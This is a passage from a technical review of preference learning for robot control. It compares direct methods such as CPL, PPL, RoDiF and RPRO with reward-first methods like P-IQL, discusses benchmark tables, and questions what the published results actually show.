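| Task | CPL, one policy | PPL, one policy | CPL, mixed | PPL, mixed |
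|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 26.5 | 87.2 | 18.0 | 83.8 |
| Button pressing | 63.7 | 87.3 | 50.8 | 83.5 |
| Door opening | 28.5 | 49.3 | 18.5 | 34.3 |
| Drawer opening | 50.1 | 68.5 | 32.1 | 60.8 |
| Plate sliding | 65.1 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| Sweeping | 72.9 | 73.9 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Average | 51.1 | 71.7 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL did much better overall, and adding weak recordings hurt it less. With dense comparisons, PPL averaged 68.2 against 50.9 on data from one policy, and 57.5 against 34.1 on mixed data. PPL did better with sparse data than with dense, which suggests that it benefits more from data that covers many different states than from many comparisons of the same clips.

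But likelihood mismatch explains little of this. The contradiction in the two-policy example needs two policies, yet PPL already led by 21 points on sparse data from one policy, and mixing in the second widened the lead by only 5. The labels also came from the expert's value estimates, which score each clip as if the expert would take over afterwards, as CPL assumes. These labels could not reflect a weak policy's expected future mistakes, so they cannot have harmed CPL in the way the theory describes.

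CPL's low scores probably have more to do with how the researchers prepared the data. Hejna and colleagues cut recordings off after the robot succeeded, so that finished tasks would not dominate the clips, and retrained the expert's value estimates on the recordings before labelling. Cho and colleagues did neither, and acknowledge that their labels may be noisier. In their own runs on the original CPL datasets, PPL and CPL scored about the same, averaging 65.0 and 64.0 on dense data and 63.1 and 61.9 on sparse data. With dense data, CPL succeeded at bin picking 76% of the time using the original dataset and 23% using the new one, although both datasets came from policies with about 50% success.

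On the new data, CPL also scored lower on average than plain imitation of the preferred clips in all four datasets, and the two-stage baseline P-IQL beat CPL on most tasks. So these results are good evidence that PPL works better with untidy recordings, but they do little to show why.

### Guessing the policy labels

Many recordings don't identify the policy that produced them. For these, Cho and colleagues assume that the policy always takes the action it took in the recording. Every recorded action then has a probability of 1 under $\mu$, so the margin disappears and the score no longer depends on the behaviour policy. The method reduces to CPL with up to twice the weight on later steps.

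On dense data from one policy, replacing the true policy labels with guessed ones lowered PPL's average success only slightly. Since PPL led CPL by 17 points on that dataset, most of the lead must have come from something other than knowing the policy. On mixed data, PPL did substantially better with true labels than with guessed ones.

The second result is the best evidence that policy labels help, but it doesn't establish why. True labels might correct a misreading of the preferences, or they might help the learner imitate. The researchers added random noise to the robot's actions while recording. A label that describes the whole policy, as in the appendix's formula, could show which action the policy favoured before the noise was added. Giving CPL the same information through an imitation term would help separate the two explanations.

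### Does a viewer judge what would have followed?

A person comparing two clips sees only the movements on the screen, so if a skilled policy and a clumsy one each happen to take the same step towards the goal, the clips look identical. In the corridor example the regrets are 0 and 2, so the behaviour-policy version predicts that people choose the skilled policy's clip 88% of the time. People could do that only if they knew which policy produced each clip.

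People may still form an impression of the robot's skill. A gripper that has fumbled for ten seconds looks likely to fumble again, so a viewer might discount its good final position. That would fit the view of Kim and colleagues, whose team overlaps with PPL's, that people mentally continue an unfinished clip. But the continuation people imagine might match optimal behaviour, the behaviour policy or neither.

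The objection is much stronger when software labels the data. As Kim and colleagues note, many systems that teach language models to reason rate an intermediate step by having a model continue from it and measuring how often the final answer is right. The label therefore depends directly on that model. A robot simulator could produce labels in the same way, and CPL would then wrongly penalize earlier actions for a weak policy's later failures.

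Researchers could show the same short clips to two groups of people, one that has watched the robot succeed repeatedly and one that has watched it fail. If people's choices depend on what they expect the robot to do after a clip ends, the groups should differ most on clips that end in positions that take skill to exploit. Researchers could also take human choices about clips from known policies and fit a model to them twice, once with end-state values under the best policy and once with values under the policy that made each clip, then see which version better predicts unseen choices. They could start with the driving-game choices, using end-state values for a weaker driver instead of the best policy's.

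A simulated test would be easier still. Researchers could label the same mixed recordings twice, once using optimal advantages and once using the behaviour policy's regret, and train both methods on each set of labels. If PPL performed better on both sets, its lead would have little to do with the preference model.

### Learning from fresh comparisons

Cho and colleagues also argue that a fixed dataset limits what preference learning can achieve. Maximising their score under the maximum-entropy objective amounts to matching the policies that produced the preferred clips. To improve on those policies, the robot has to try its new behaviour and people have to judge it. Data collected this way always comes from several policies, because the policy changes between rounds, but the learner knows which policy produced each clip. Hejna and colleagues had left an online version of CPL to future work.

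The online version of PPL starts with an untrained policy and repeats three steps over a million simulated time steps:

1. The robot acts for 1,000 steps with its current policy.
2. The method pairs 32-step clips from the newest policy with clips from one of the last 25 policies, chosen at random. It draws three times as many clips from the newest policy as it needs and keeps those with the highest regret scores relative to the current policy. A script labels the pairs.
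3. The policy trains on all the comparisons so far.

This version gives both clips equal weight, since acting in the environment reveals when an unfamiliar action fails. With the same number of comparisons, its average success on five MetaWorld tasks was comparable to that of PEBBLE, a two-stage method from 2021. PEBBLE had the benefit of a pretraining phase in which the robot explores without rewards. PPL has no reward model or value networks and used 8.8% as many parameters as PEBBLE.

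More comparisons generally improved the results. However, Cho and colleagues found online learning quite sensitive to which clips they selected for comparison, and say that this needs further analysis. The sensitivity matters because a person can answer only a limited number of questions, and the selection rule in step 2 also needs tuning.

### Learning from small changes to the policy

PPL, CPL and direct preference optimization (DPO) all rely on a formula that connects the best policy to the reward. Zhang and Ying (2024) don't use such a formula in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. They change the policy slightly, ask people whether the result is better, and move the policy in the direction people prefer. Their method works when outcomes depend on chance, where DPO's formula fails, and it doesn't require a trajectory's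 score to be a sum over steps.

Let $\theta$ be the policy's $d$ adjustable numbers. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick a random direction $v$ of length 1 and create a second policy with parameters $\theta + \delta v$, for a small distance $\delta$.
2. Run both policies $N$ times to get $N$ pairs of trajectories.
3. Ask $M$ people about each pair, and let $p_n$ be the share who prefer the changed policy's trajectory in pair $n$.
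4. Convert the shares into log-odds, average them, and update $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\frac{d}{\delta}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \log \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\Big)\,v.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds in step 4 estimate the difference in return between two trajectories. If 600 of 1,000 people prefer the changed policy's trajectory, the estimated difference is 0.41. With only one person's answer, the share who prefer that trajectory would be 0 or 1 and the log-odds would be infinite, so the method needs many people per pair and keeps each share between 0.001 and 0.999.

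Zhang and Ying prove that the method approaches a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might be better. Their upper bound on the number of answers needed grows with the eighth power of $d$, so doubling the size of the policy multiplies the bound by 256. Real problems may need far fewer answers, but the bound doesn't show that the method is practical for neural networks with thousands of parameters.

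The test used a policy with 100 parameters on a 25-cell grid where each move had a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. The table shows the average return of the final policies. The Weibull model is an alternative to Bradley–Terry in which the order of presentation affects the answer.

| Method | Bradley–Terry, 1,000 raters | Weibull, 1,000 raters | Weibull, 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
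| Zeroth-order method | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| The same, changing some parameters at a time | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| DPO with the current policy as reference | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| DPO with a fixed reference | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

The lead over the two-stage method is small in the first column, where each result has a margin of error of about 0.09. That margin comes from evaluating the final policies repeatedly and doesn't include variation between training runs.

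Zhang and Ying partly blame DPO's failure on random outcomes, but the two DPO rows suggest that the fixed reference policy was another cause. According to their description, the two versions differed in little except the reference policy, and replacing the fixed one recovered nearly six points. Random outcomes can account for only a small part of the loss.

The method needs too much human time to be usable in its current form. Training used 1,000 rounds of 1,000 pairs, with up to 1,000 simulated raters judging each pair, for a total of up to a billion answers. At three to five seconds per answer, a billion answers would take 95 to 158 years of uninterrupted work. The version with 100 raters would still take about 10 to 16 years. Zhang and Ying suggest using AI raters or reusing answers from earlier rounds.

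### Turning corrections into comparisons

A person supervising a robot can also give feedback by taking over the controls. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) turn each takeover into several comparisons. Their method is also called PPL, but it is unrelated to policy-labeled preference learning.

Before the robot acts, a predictor estimates where the proposed action would lead over the next ten steps (about one second) and draws the path on the screen. If the path ends in a crash, the person takes over. The method then records the person's action as preferred to the robot's, both in the current state and in the first $L$ states of the predicted path. The two actions in each pair share a state, so the state values cancel. The loss compares the log-probabilities of the two actions without a reference policy and adds an imitation term on the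 person's actions.

This design also removes the need to guess what a viewer imagines, because the viewer sees and judges a forecast of what the current policy's action would lead to.

The weak point is the assumption that the same correction stays right in later states. Steering left may avoid a car now but hit a barrier half a second later. A longer $L$ covers more of the dangerous states but also produces more wrong labels. In a driving simulator, success was highest at $L = 4$.

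Five students with driving licences trained the simulated car. After 12 minutes of training and 10,000 steps, of which people controlled about 2,900, it completed 76% of test drives. The next best method, which learns from takeovers through a value function, reached 46% and needed people to drive for 4,900 steps. A car trained only to imitate 20,000 steps of human driving never completed a test drive.

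With a neural network in the person's place, Cai and colleagues measured what each part contributed:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| With the DPO loss and a pretrained reference policy | 80% |
| With a simple physics model as predictor | 78% |
| Imitation term only | 42% |
| Preferred actions only, imitated in the predicted states | 36% |
| Preference loss only | 4% |

Adding the preference loss to imitation almost doubled its success, but the preference loss alone was nearly useless, as in the experiments where DPO collapsed without an added constraint. Imitating the preferred actions in predicted states scored low, which suggests that the rejected actions matter. A correction borrowed from an earlier moment may be a poor action to copy exactly but still better than the action that would have caused the crash.

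Cai and colleagues also tested the method on two simulated robot-arm tasks, again with a network as the expert. It wiped a table successfully in 80% of trials after 2,000 steps, compared with 58% for the next best method after 4,000. When the arm had to place a metal ring over a peg, the method succeeded in 51% of trials and the next best method in 35%, both after 200,000 steps. The expert itself succeeded in only 60%. Cai and colleagues have not tried the method on a physical robot, where the predictor would have to forecast contact and slipping as well as motion.

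## Do direct methods scale to images, many joints and diffusion policies?

Most experiments so far used small networks that take a list of positions and angles and output one action. Robots outside simulators often rely on cameras, some have dozens of joints, and many newer ones run diffusion or flow policies. Camera images mainly make training slower and use more memory. With many joints, the question is whether value functions fail while direct methods still work. Diffusion and flow policies pose the hardest problem because contrastive preference learning (CPL) and direct preference optimization (DPO) need the log-probability of each action, which these policies don't readily provide.

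### Learning from camera images

Hejna and colleagues rendered their MetaWorld recordings as 64-by-64-pixel images and trained CPL and the two-stage baseline P-IQL on them. They took the network design from DrQ-v2, an algorithm for reinforcement learning from images, and augmented the training data by randomly shifting the images slightly. They kept the other settings from their experiments without images. The table lists the computing resources used for 200,000 training steps on one graphics card.

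| Method | Networks to train | Parameters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | Reward, $Q$, $V$ and policy | 9.6 million | 16.5 hours |
| CPL | Policy | 2.1 million | 10.2 hours |

Dropping three networks cut CPL's parameter count by 78% but its training time by only 38%. These savings apply only during training, since a finished robot runs only a policy under either method. With sparse comparisons, the two methods succeeded about equally often on most tasks, so CPL's advantage there was that it trained faster and with fewer parameters.

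P-IQL improved substantially when it switched from states to augmented images, while supervised imitation improved only moderately. Hejna and colleagues suspect that augmentation helps the value networks in particular. This makes sense because a $Q$-network learns partly from its own estimates for the next state. If its estimate changes when the image shifts by two pixels, that error enters the next target and spreads with repeated updates. Training on randomly shifted images teaches the network to give the same scene the same value. CPL's targets are people's choices, which stay fixed during training, so CPL has fewer such errors to remove. But the switch to images also changed the network and its input, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of augmentation.

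CPL's main problem with images is memory use. Comparing two 64-step clips requires the network to process 128 images. The loss gradient for each action depends on the predicted probability of the person's choice, which depends on every action in both clips. A standard program therefore keeps its intermediate results for all 128 images until it has that probability, and longer clips need proportionally more memory. P-IQL needs whole clips only for its reward model and can train its other networks on single steps. A CPL program could save memory by calculating the probability first and then reprocessing the clips in pieces, but it would have to process each image twice.

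Researchers have found ways to train larger models with less computation. In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) used a version of CPL to fine-tune GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters. They froze the part that processes images and instructions, stored its outputs, and trained only the part that generates actions. The model also plans actions in groups of 16, called action chunks, so a 160-step clip adds 10 terms to the loss instead of 160. The images came from two cameras at 256 by 256 pixels, so this is better evidence that direct methods scale than the MetaWorld experiment, although both took place in simulation.

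### The hand with 24 joints

An and colleagues got their most striking result on the pen-handling task, where their distance-based method, DPPO, averaged 75.7. Two offline reinforcement learning algorithms that received the task's true reward averaged only 52.6 (implicit Q-learning, or IQL) and 43.3 (conservative Q-learning). Each action in this task consists of 24 numbers, compared with 3 to 9 in the other tasks, and An and colleagues conjecture that value learning works poorly with so many dimensions.

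The Kitchen task offers some support. It also has a sparse reward and human demonstrations, but only nine joints. IQL with the true reward scored slightly higher than DPPO there, 54.7 against 51.0. However, the Kitchen and pen tasks differ in many ways besides the number of joints. IQL's scores on the pen datasets had a standard deviation of about 37 points over five training runs, so chance could explain part of its 23-point deficit.

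The conjecture also needs a more precise explanation. Searching all possible actions for the best one is harder in 24 dimensions than in three, but IQL avoids that search. It could still perform worse in 24 dimensions because a few recordings cover a large action space thinly, which makes $Q$ harder to estimate.

A simpler explanation is that DPPO scored high because it stayed close to human demonstrations that were already good. The human labels can hardly explain the score, since more than half of them contradicted the task's reward. If imitation produced the score, we can learn little about value functions from the pen result.

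Extra joints can also affect distance-based methods. Suppose one important joint differs from the recording by 0.2. If the other joints match, this adds 0.2 to DPPO's distance. If 23 other joints are each off by 0.3, the same error adds only 0.014, because DPPO takes a single straight-line distance over all joints. CPL with a fixed-width bell curve adds up squared distances, so the error adds 0.04 in both cases.

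A good test would vary the number of controls within one task. Researchers could let the policy set 3, 6, 12 or 24 combinations of the hand's joints, with each combination moving several joints together as in the recordings. They could train IQL on the true reward, DPPO on the human labels, and a third policy with plain behaviour cloning. If value learning is the problem, IQL should fall further behind the other two as the number of controls grows. An easier check would be to shuffle DPPO's labels. If the score stayed near 75, that would mean the preferences had contributed almost nothing.

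Direct losses can at least handle large outputs. Wu and colleagues' policy for a two-armed robot generates 50 steps at once, each with 20 numbers, for a total of 1,000. But neighbouring steps are closely related, and the policy had already learned from hundreds of demonstrations, so this task may be easier than others with outputs this large.

### Why the log-probability is missing

Unlike a single bell curve, a diffusion policy can represent two separate ways of gripping a handle. It starts with random noise $a^K$ and removes the noise in $K$ steps to reach an action $a^0$. Each step draws from a bell curve whose centre depends on the network, so the probability of a single step is easy to calculate. But many different paths can end in the same action, and the action's probability combines all of them:

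$$\pi(a^0|s) = \int p(a^K) \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(a^{k-1}|a^k,s)\; da^1 \cdots da^K.$$

For a neural network, this integral has no simple formula. For a flow policy, the calculation requires tracking how the velocity field expands or contracts the space of actions along the whole path, which takes a lot of computation for a chunk of 1,000 numbers.

DPPO seems to avoid the problem because its distance needs only sampled actions. But the distance does not measure whether a policy can represent several distinct ways to do a task, which is what makes diffusion policies useful. Suppose half the preferred clips grip the handle at −1 and half at 1. A policy that uses both grips equally often has an average distance of 1 from these clips, the same as a policy that always reaches for 0, where there is nothing to grip.

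### Making each denoising step a decision

*RoDiF* (February 2026) treats the whole path from noise to action as the robot's decision. The log-probability of a path is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so the path's implicit reward is

$$\beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{p_\theta(a^{k-1}|a^k,s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{k-1}|a^k,s)},$$

where $\theta$ marks the policy in training. The loss applies DPO to the difference between a preferred and a rejected path, without a reward model or value function.

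This sum is the exact log-ratio for the denoising path, but not for the final action, so the loss can penalise the robot for reaching the same action by a different path. The loss also needs the noisy intermediate actions. A robot can save these while it acts, but human demonstrations don't contain them. The policies in *RoDiF* used 4 to 20 denoising steps, and each step adds one term for the policy and another for the reference.

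The other half of the method deals with wrong labels. Under the ordinary DPO loss, a flipped label has the most influence when it strongly conflicts with the policy. *RoDiF* instead gives each comparison a score between 0 and 1, based on how well the policy matches the label. Training aims for a total score equal to a set share of the number of comparisons. If the researcher allows for 30% wrong labels, a total of about 70 is enough for 100 comparisons. A comparison whose label strongly conflicts with the policy scores near 0 and has little influence on training.

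The experiments used five simulated robot-arm tasks, with 20 to 65 trajectories in each of the preferred and rejected sets. The researchers chose one known behaviour, such as passing obstacles on the left, and labelled every trajectory that showed it as preferred, so nobody compared clips by eye. The table gives the share of attempts that showed the chosen behaviour.

| Chosen behaviour | Before | Correct labels | 30% flipped |
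|---|---|---|---|
| Passing obstacles on the left | 20% | 88% | 84% |
| Pushing a chosen block first | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| Sorting red before blue | 23% | 38% | 33% |
| Pushing a box from the inside | 82% | 90% | 86% |
| Stacking colours in a set order | 26% | 52% | 41% |

The method tolerated these errors well, while the ordinary DPO loss did worse as more labels were wrong. But random flips are a mild form of error. In the obstacle task, each of 20 preferred trajectories was compared with all 20 rejected ones, so with 30% of the labels flipped, each preferred trajectory still won about 14 of its 20 comparisons. If a person consistently misjudged one kind of movement, the correct labels for that movement wouldn't be in the majority. In the first two tasks, the researchers also raised the allowance for wrong labels as the actual error rate rose, but a robot's owner wouldn't know that rate.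 The other three tasks used one fixed allowance, which is more realistic, and two of them improved much less.

### Replacing the log-probability with an error

More commonly, researchers use the error from the policy's original training, as Wu and colleagues did in their test of DPO. To train a flow policy, a program blends a recorded action $a$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ at a random time $u$ between 0 and 1:

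$$a_u = (1-u)\varepsilon + ua.$$

The network $v_\theta$ has to predict the velocity from the noise to the action, and its error is

$$e_\theta(s,a) = \lVert (a-\varepsilon) - v_\theta(a_u,u,s)\rVert^2.$$

A policy that often produces an action usually has a low error on it. Luu and colleagues therefore replace each log-ratio in CPL with a difference between two errors:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \text{logistic}\Big(\!-\alpha\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(e_\theta(s_t^+,a_t^+) - e_{\text{ref}}(s_t^+,a_t^+)\big) - \sum_t \gamma^t\big(e_\theta(s_t^-,a_t^-) - e_{\text{ref}}(s_t^-,a_t^-)\big)\Big]\Big).$$

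The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected clips, and the average is over comparisons and random draws of noise and time. Suppose each clip contains one chunk, and the reference policy has an error of 0.50 on both, while the current policy's error is 0.40 on the preferred chunk and 0.55 on the rejected one. At $\alpha = 10$, the predicted chance of the correct choice is 82% and the loss is 0.20. For diffusion policies, the loss has the same form but uses the error in predicting the noise.

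Calculating the error takes one pass through the network instead of one for every denoising step, and it works on any recording. But the loss no longer ties scores to probabilities. CPL recovers the best policy from unlimited data partly because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, and prediction errors have no such constraint. Even a perfect network can have high errors. When two grips are equally good, the network can't tell from early noise which one it will become, so it predicts an average of the two velocities. The random draws also add noise to every comparison, though using the same draws for the current policy and the reference reduces it.

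The substitution also allows the runaway errors on rejected actions that destabilised DPO in earlier robot experiments. Luu and colleagues limited these errors in their GR00T experiment by giving the rejected clip a quarter of the weight and capping each chunk's contribution.

Forward-KL preference optimisation (Shan et al., 2024) was an early example of this approach and also needs no reward model. *RoDiF* criticises it for approximating the log-probability with a lower bound, which biases the loss. The criticism applies to later methods too, because the difference between two lower bounds can rise while the difference between the true log-probabilities falls.

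### Corrections on a real robot

RPRO, which Wu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, combines DPO, imitation and the proximal regulariser, the combination that did best in their container-packing test. They tried it on four real tasks, including pushing a cap onto a pen in mid-air and inserting a USB plug. A person corrected the robot's failures in three rounds, which produced 90 to 161 pairs of failed and corrected movements per task.

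The table shows the published success rates, averaged over the four tasks and two base models. DAgger is an established method that trains a robot to imitate corrections.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| DAgger | 84.1% |
| DAgger with more weight on new corrections | 89.3% |
| DPO-style loss on whole trajectories | 91.3% |
| PI0.6*, which takes a good-or-bad signal as an input | 91.5% |
| RPRO | 96.0% |

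RPRO has no reward model or value function, so it is a fully direct method. It outperformed both versions of DAgger, which suggests that the failed movements contain useful information beyond the corrections. RPRO also avoids CPL's memory problem because it compares single chunks. CPL compares whole trajectories and had to leave out some states to fit each one into memory, which Wu and colleagues give as one reason for its lower success.

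But RPRO needs an operator to demonstrate every correction, not just choose between two clips. Much of its training also isn't preference learning, because the preferred and rejected actions are identical for states on a corrected path or in an ordinary demonstration. The comparison term then cancels, leaving only imitation and the regulariser. The results support adding comparisons to imitation when a skilled operator is available, but they don't show that comparisons alone could train such a robot.

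### Labels from a progress score

Progress-guided preference generation (Luu et al., October 2026) uses no human labels. A program compares camera images of the robot with a few demonstrations and scores how far the robot has progressed through the demonstrated stages in the right order. For each pair of clips, it labels the one with the larger gain in progress as preferred, and it discards pairs that are nearly tied.

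The method learns no reward model from preferences, but it uses a reward to create the preference labels. Luu and colleagues define each step's reward as the progress gained in that step, then compare the totals. The method is therefore direct only once the labels exist, and its results provide little evidence about learning from people.

The labelling formula had a large effect on success in these experiments. A clip's score is its final progress minus its starting progress. If progress is a good estimate of a state's value and there is no other reward, this score is the negative of the clip's regret, which CPL assumes determines preferences. When the researchers instead summed the progress at every step, average success on five simulated tasks fell from 74.5% to 46.7%. That sum favours clips from late in the task, whatever the robot does in them.

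For GR00T, the researchers used a simulated set of ten household tasks, with five demonstrations and 20 recorded attempts per task. The program produced 47,878 labels from these. A person taking three to five seconds per label would need 40 to 66 hours to provide as many. Training raised average success from 50.5% to 72.1%, compared with 64.8% for imitating the demonstrations and the successful attempts. The robot still almost always failed to put two moka pots on a stove. None of the 20 recorded attempts at that task had succeeded, so the comparisons included no successful attempts by the robot.

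### Pushing past the recorded behaviour

PrefPI, the September 2026 method of Rho and colleagues, needs neither action probabilities nor a loss on pairs. In each round, the robot makes 30 to 50 attempts and a person selects the best ones. One branch of the policy learns to imitate the selected attempts and another learns to imitate all successful attempts so far. The robot then acts with the combined velocity

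$$v = v_{\text{all}} + w\,(v_{\text{selected}} - v_{\text{all}}).$$

If the upward velocity is 1.0 in the general branch and 1.2 in the selected one, the result at $w = 5$ is 2.0. Plain imitation of the selected attempts, which corresponds to $w = 1$, would give 1.2. The larger $w$ lets the robot go beyond the behaviour the person saw, and the next round starts from this new behaviour. Rho and colleagues prove that raising $w$ never makes the average behaviour less preferred, but the proof covers an idealised version that reweights whole trajectories.

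On a real robot arm, PrefPI used 150 labelled attempts over three rounds to raise the arm's carrying height for a cube from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. In a separate speed test, another 150 attempts cut the task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds. PrefPI has no reward model, but it needs a record of which attempts succeeded. In simulation, a formula such as maximum height ranked the attempts for detours, so those rankings were more consistent than a person's would be.

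PrefPI depends on variety in the initial policy. One initial policy learned from demonstrations of carrying a bowl at heights from 12.5 to 17.5 cm, and another from demonstrations at 14 to 16 cm. PrefPI raised the first policy's carrying height to about 24 cm with more than 85% success. It raised the second's to only about 20 cm, and success fell to roughly 50%. With little variation to learn from, the difference between the two branches may be too unclear to amplify safely.

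In one simulated task, where the arm had to take a wide detour before lifting a cube, PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%. FDPP, a two-stage method that trains a diffusion policy with a learned reward, made a larger detour and succeeded more often. But it used about twice as many robot attempts and did worse than PrefPI on the other two tests of unfamiliar behaviour.

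## Do direct methods beat learning a reward first?

Neither direct methods nor two-stage methods, which learn a reward first, win consistently in published experiments. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), a direct method, beat the two-stage baseline P-IQL in one study and lost to it in another on the same six tasks. On the most widely used human labels, scores for the same two-stage method differ more between research groups than direct and two-stage methods differ from each other. In theory, both approaches lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. In practice, the better choice depends on what the networks can represent, what the recordings cover and whether the robot can practise.

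### What each method learns

| Method | What it fits to the comparisons | What else it trains |
|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | A reward network | $Q$, $V$ and the policy |
| Preference Transformer | A reward network that also takes earlier steps into account | $Q$, $V$ and the policy |
| Inverse preference learning (IPL) | $Q$ | $V$ and the policy |
| CPL | The policy | Nothing, or a preference predictor when labels are scarce |
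| Policy-labeled preference learning (PPL) | The policy | Nothing, but it uses policy labels |
| DPPO | A preference predictor for whole clips | The policy |
| OPPO | A code for the preferred behaviour | An encoder and a policy that imitates recordings |
| FB-PbRL | A task vector and features of each state | A model of future visits and the policy |

Most comparisons between direct methods and methods that learn a reward first change several parts of the algorithm at once. CPL and P-IQL assume different preference models and train their policies differently, and only P-IQL learns value functions. The comparison between IPL and P-IQL is cleaner because Hejna and Sadigh used the same reinforcement learning algorithm for both and changed only the source of the reward.

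### CPL against P-IQL

Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with P-IQL on six MetaWorld tasks. When the input was positions and angles and comparisons were sparse, CPL beat P-IQL on five tasks, with especially large leads in pressing a button, picking from a bin and sweeping an object into a hole. CPL succeeded in 68% of attempts on average, compared with 44% for the policies that generated the data. When the input was camera images, CPL won four tasks and tied one with dense comparisons, but the two methods performed about equally with sparse ones.

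The researchers also tested PPO, a two-stage method that trains a policy in the simulator using the learned reward. It collected 3.84 million extra steps, which gave it 4 to 25 times as much data as CPL, but it still didn't consistently beat CPL. However, PPO was very sensitive to the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so better tuning might have improved its results.

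Cho and colleagues got the opposite result. They ran CPL and P-IQL on the same six tasks with four new datasets, and P-IQL scored higher in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks.

| Dataset | P-IQL | CPL | PPL | Imitation of preferred clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 58.4 |
| One policy, sparse | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 | 55.4 |
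| Mixed policies, dense | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 | 42.7 |
| Mixed policies, sparse | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 | 44.0 |

PPL, their own direct method, had the highest average on every dataset, but it beat P-IQL in only 14 of the 24 combinations. Much of its lead over P-IQL came from bin picking. Without that task, the lead is less than 5 points on every dataset.

Cho and colleagues reproduced most of CPL's published scores with the original code and data, so a faulty version of CPL is unlikely to explain the reversal. But their new recordings were messier, the labels were probably noisier, and they used smaller policy networks without dropout.

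Noisy labels may harm CPL more than P-IQL because of how each method trains its policy. P-IQL only reweights its imitation of recorded actions, so even with poor weights the robot does roughly what the recordings contain. CPL also pushes the policy away from rejected actions, so a wrong label can make a good action less likely. P-IQL scored above plain imitation on all four datasets and CPL scored below it, which fits this explanation.

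Absolute scores from the two studies aren't comparable because the training data differed in quality. With dense comparisons, policies trained with CPL pressed the button in about 25% of attempts in the original study and 64% in the new one. The attempts in the original data succeeded 16% of the time, compared with about 50% for those in the new data.

### Whose formula produced the labels?

A script labelled the clips in both studies using the regret formula. CPL assumes this formula, while P-IQL assumes people judge by partial return, so the labels might have given CPL an unfair advantage.

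Hejna and colleagues argue that preferences that follow regret should have helped P-IQL instead. With such preferences, P-IQL's reward network approximates the optimal advantage, which is easy to learn from as a reward and leaves the best policy unchanged.

But P-IQL adds up the network's errors over many future steps, so the regret labels could still have favoured CPL. The labels can't fully explain CPL's success, because Cho and colleagues also used regret labels and found that P-IQL did better.

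An and colleagues tested DPPO, their distance-based direct method, with scripted labels that suited Preference Transformer, which learns a reward first. The script always preferred the clip with the larger total reward. Preference Transformer assumes the same rule, but with random mistakes. DPPO still had the higher average score. Both methods scored about as they had with human labels, but Preference Transformer did much worse with scripted labels when the researchers paired it with conservative Q-learning. A ranking based on scripted labels therefore may not hold for human labels.

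### The same human labels, very different baselines

Preference Transformer collected human comparisons for two simulated D4RL robots, the one-legged Hopper and a two-legged walker, and several groups have used them. The table lists published scores on the four datasets that all these groups used. "Reward network" means an ordinary reward network followed by implicit Q-learning (IQL), as in P-IQL.

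| Method | Who ran it | Hopper, medium-replay | Hopper, medium-expert | Walker, medium-replay | Walker, medium-expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward network | Preference Transformer's creators | 11.6 | 57.8 | 72.1 | 108.3 | 62.4 |
| Reward network | Hejna and colleagues | 60.2 | 88.6 | 71.6 | 99.9 | 80.1 |
| Reward network | Hejna and Sadigh | 70.2 | 103.0 | 68.8 | 109.1 | 87.8 |
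| Preference Transformer | An and colleagues | 59.7 | 67.8 | 43.3 | 109.8 | 70.2 |
| Preference Transformer | Its creators | 84.5 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 110.1 | 83.7 |
| Preference Transformer | Hejna and colleagues | 78.9 | 86.7 | 76.6 | 110.2 | 88.1 |
| IPL | Hejna and Sadigh | 73.6 | 74.5 | 59.9 | 108.5 | 79.1 |
| CPL | Hejna and colleagues | 72.4 | 109.1 | 48.3 | 109.2 | 84.8 |
| DPPO | An and colleagues | 73.2 | 107.2 | 50.9 | 108.6 | 85.0 |

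The three direct methods average between 79 and 85. The reward network ranges from 62 to 88 depending on who ran it, and Preference Transformer from 70 to 88. A direct method can look much better or slightly worse than the two-stage approach, depending on which baseline result it is compared with.

An and colleagues report that DPPO averages 78.8 over six locomotion datasets, compared with 67.8 for Preference Transformer. But on the four datasets in the table, the Preference Transformer run by Hejna and colleagues scores higher than DPPO. Part of the difference comes from the labels, because An and colleagues used only 100 of the 500 available comparisons for the Walker medium-replay dataset. They also varied the number of labels on both Hopper datasets and found DPPO ahead at every size. However, with 200 labels on Hopper medium-replay, their Preference Transformer policy stood still, so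 it was probably not performing as well as it could.

The scoring rules differ too. Hejna and Sadigh report the score after a million training steps, while Hejna and colleagues report the peak of a smoothed learning curve. Since direct methods can overfit early, the peak may overstate CPL's performance.

CPL's results are still impressive for a method without value functions, because it learned from only 100 or 500 human comparisons and a preference predictor fitted to them. CPL and DPPO did best on Hopper medium-expert, where they outscored every two-stage run in the table. On Walker medium-replay, they scored about 20 points below most two-stage runs.

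One possible reason is the quality of the recordings. Medium-expert data contains plenty of good behaviour to copy, while medium-replay data comes from an agent that was still learning, so a method may have to combine useful parts of different recordings. Value functions can do this, and IPL, which still uses them, scored between the other direct methods and most of the two-stage runs. Hejna and colleagues instead suggest that the rule-based labels for this dataset don't follow the regret model. Hopper medium-replay doesn't fit the first explanation well, since CPL and DPPO still performed well there.

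DPPO's lead over Preference Transformer was larger on the pen-handling task, 75.7 against 48.0, but it may have come mainly from imitating good demonstrations.

The comparison between IPL and a reward network covers eight datasets, including four robot-arm ones:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
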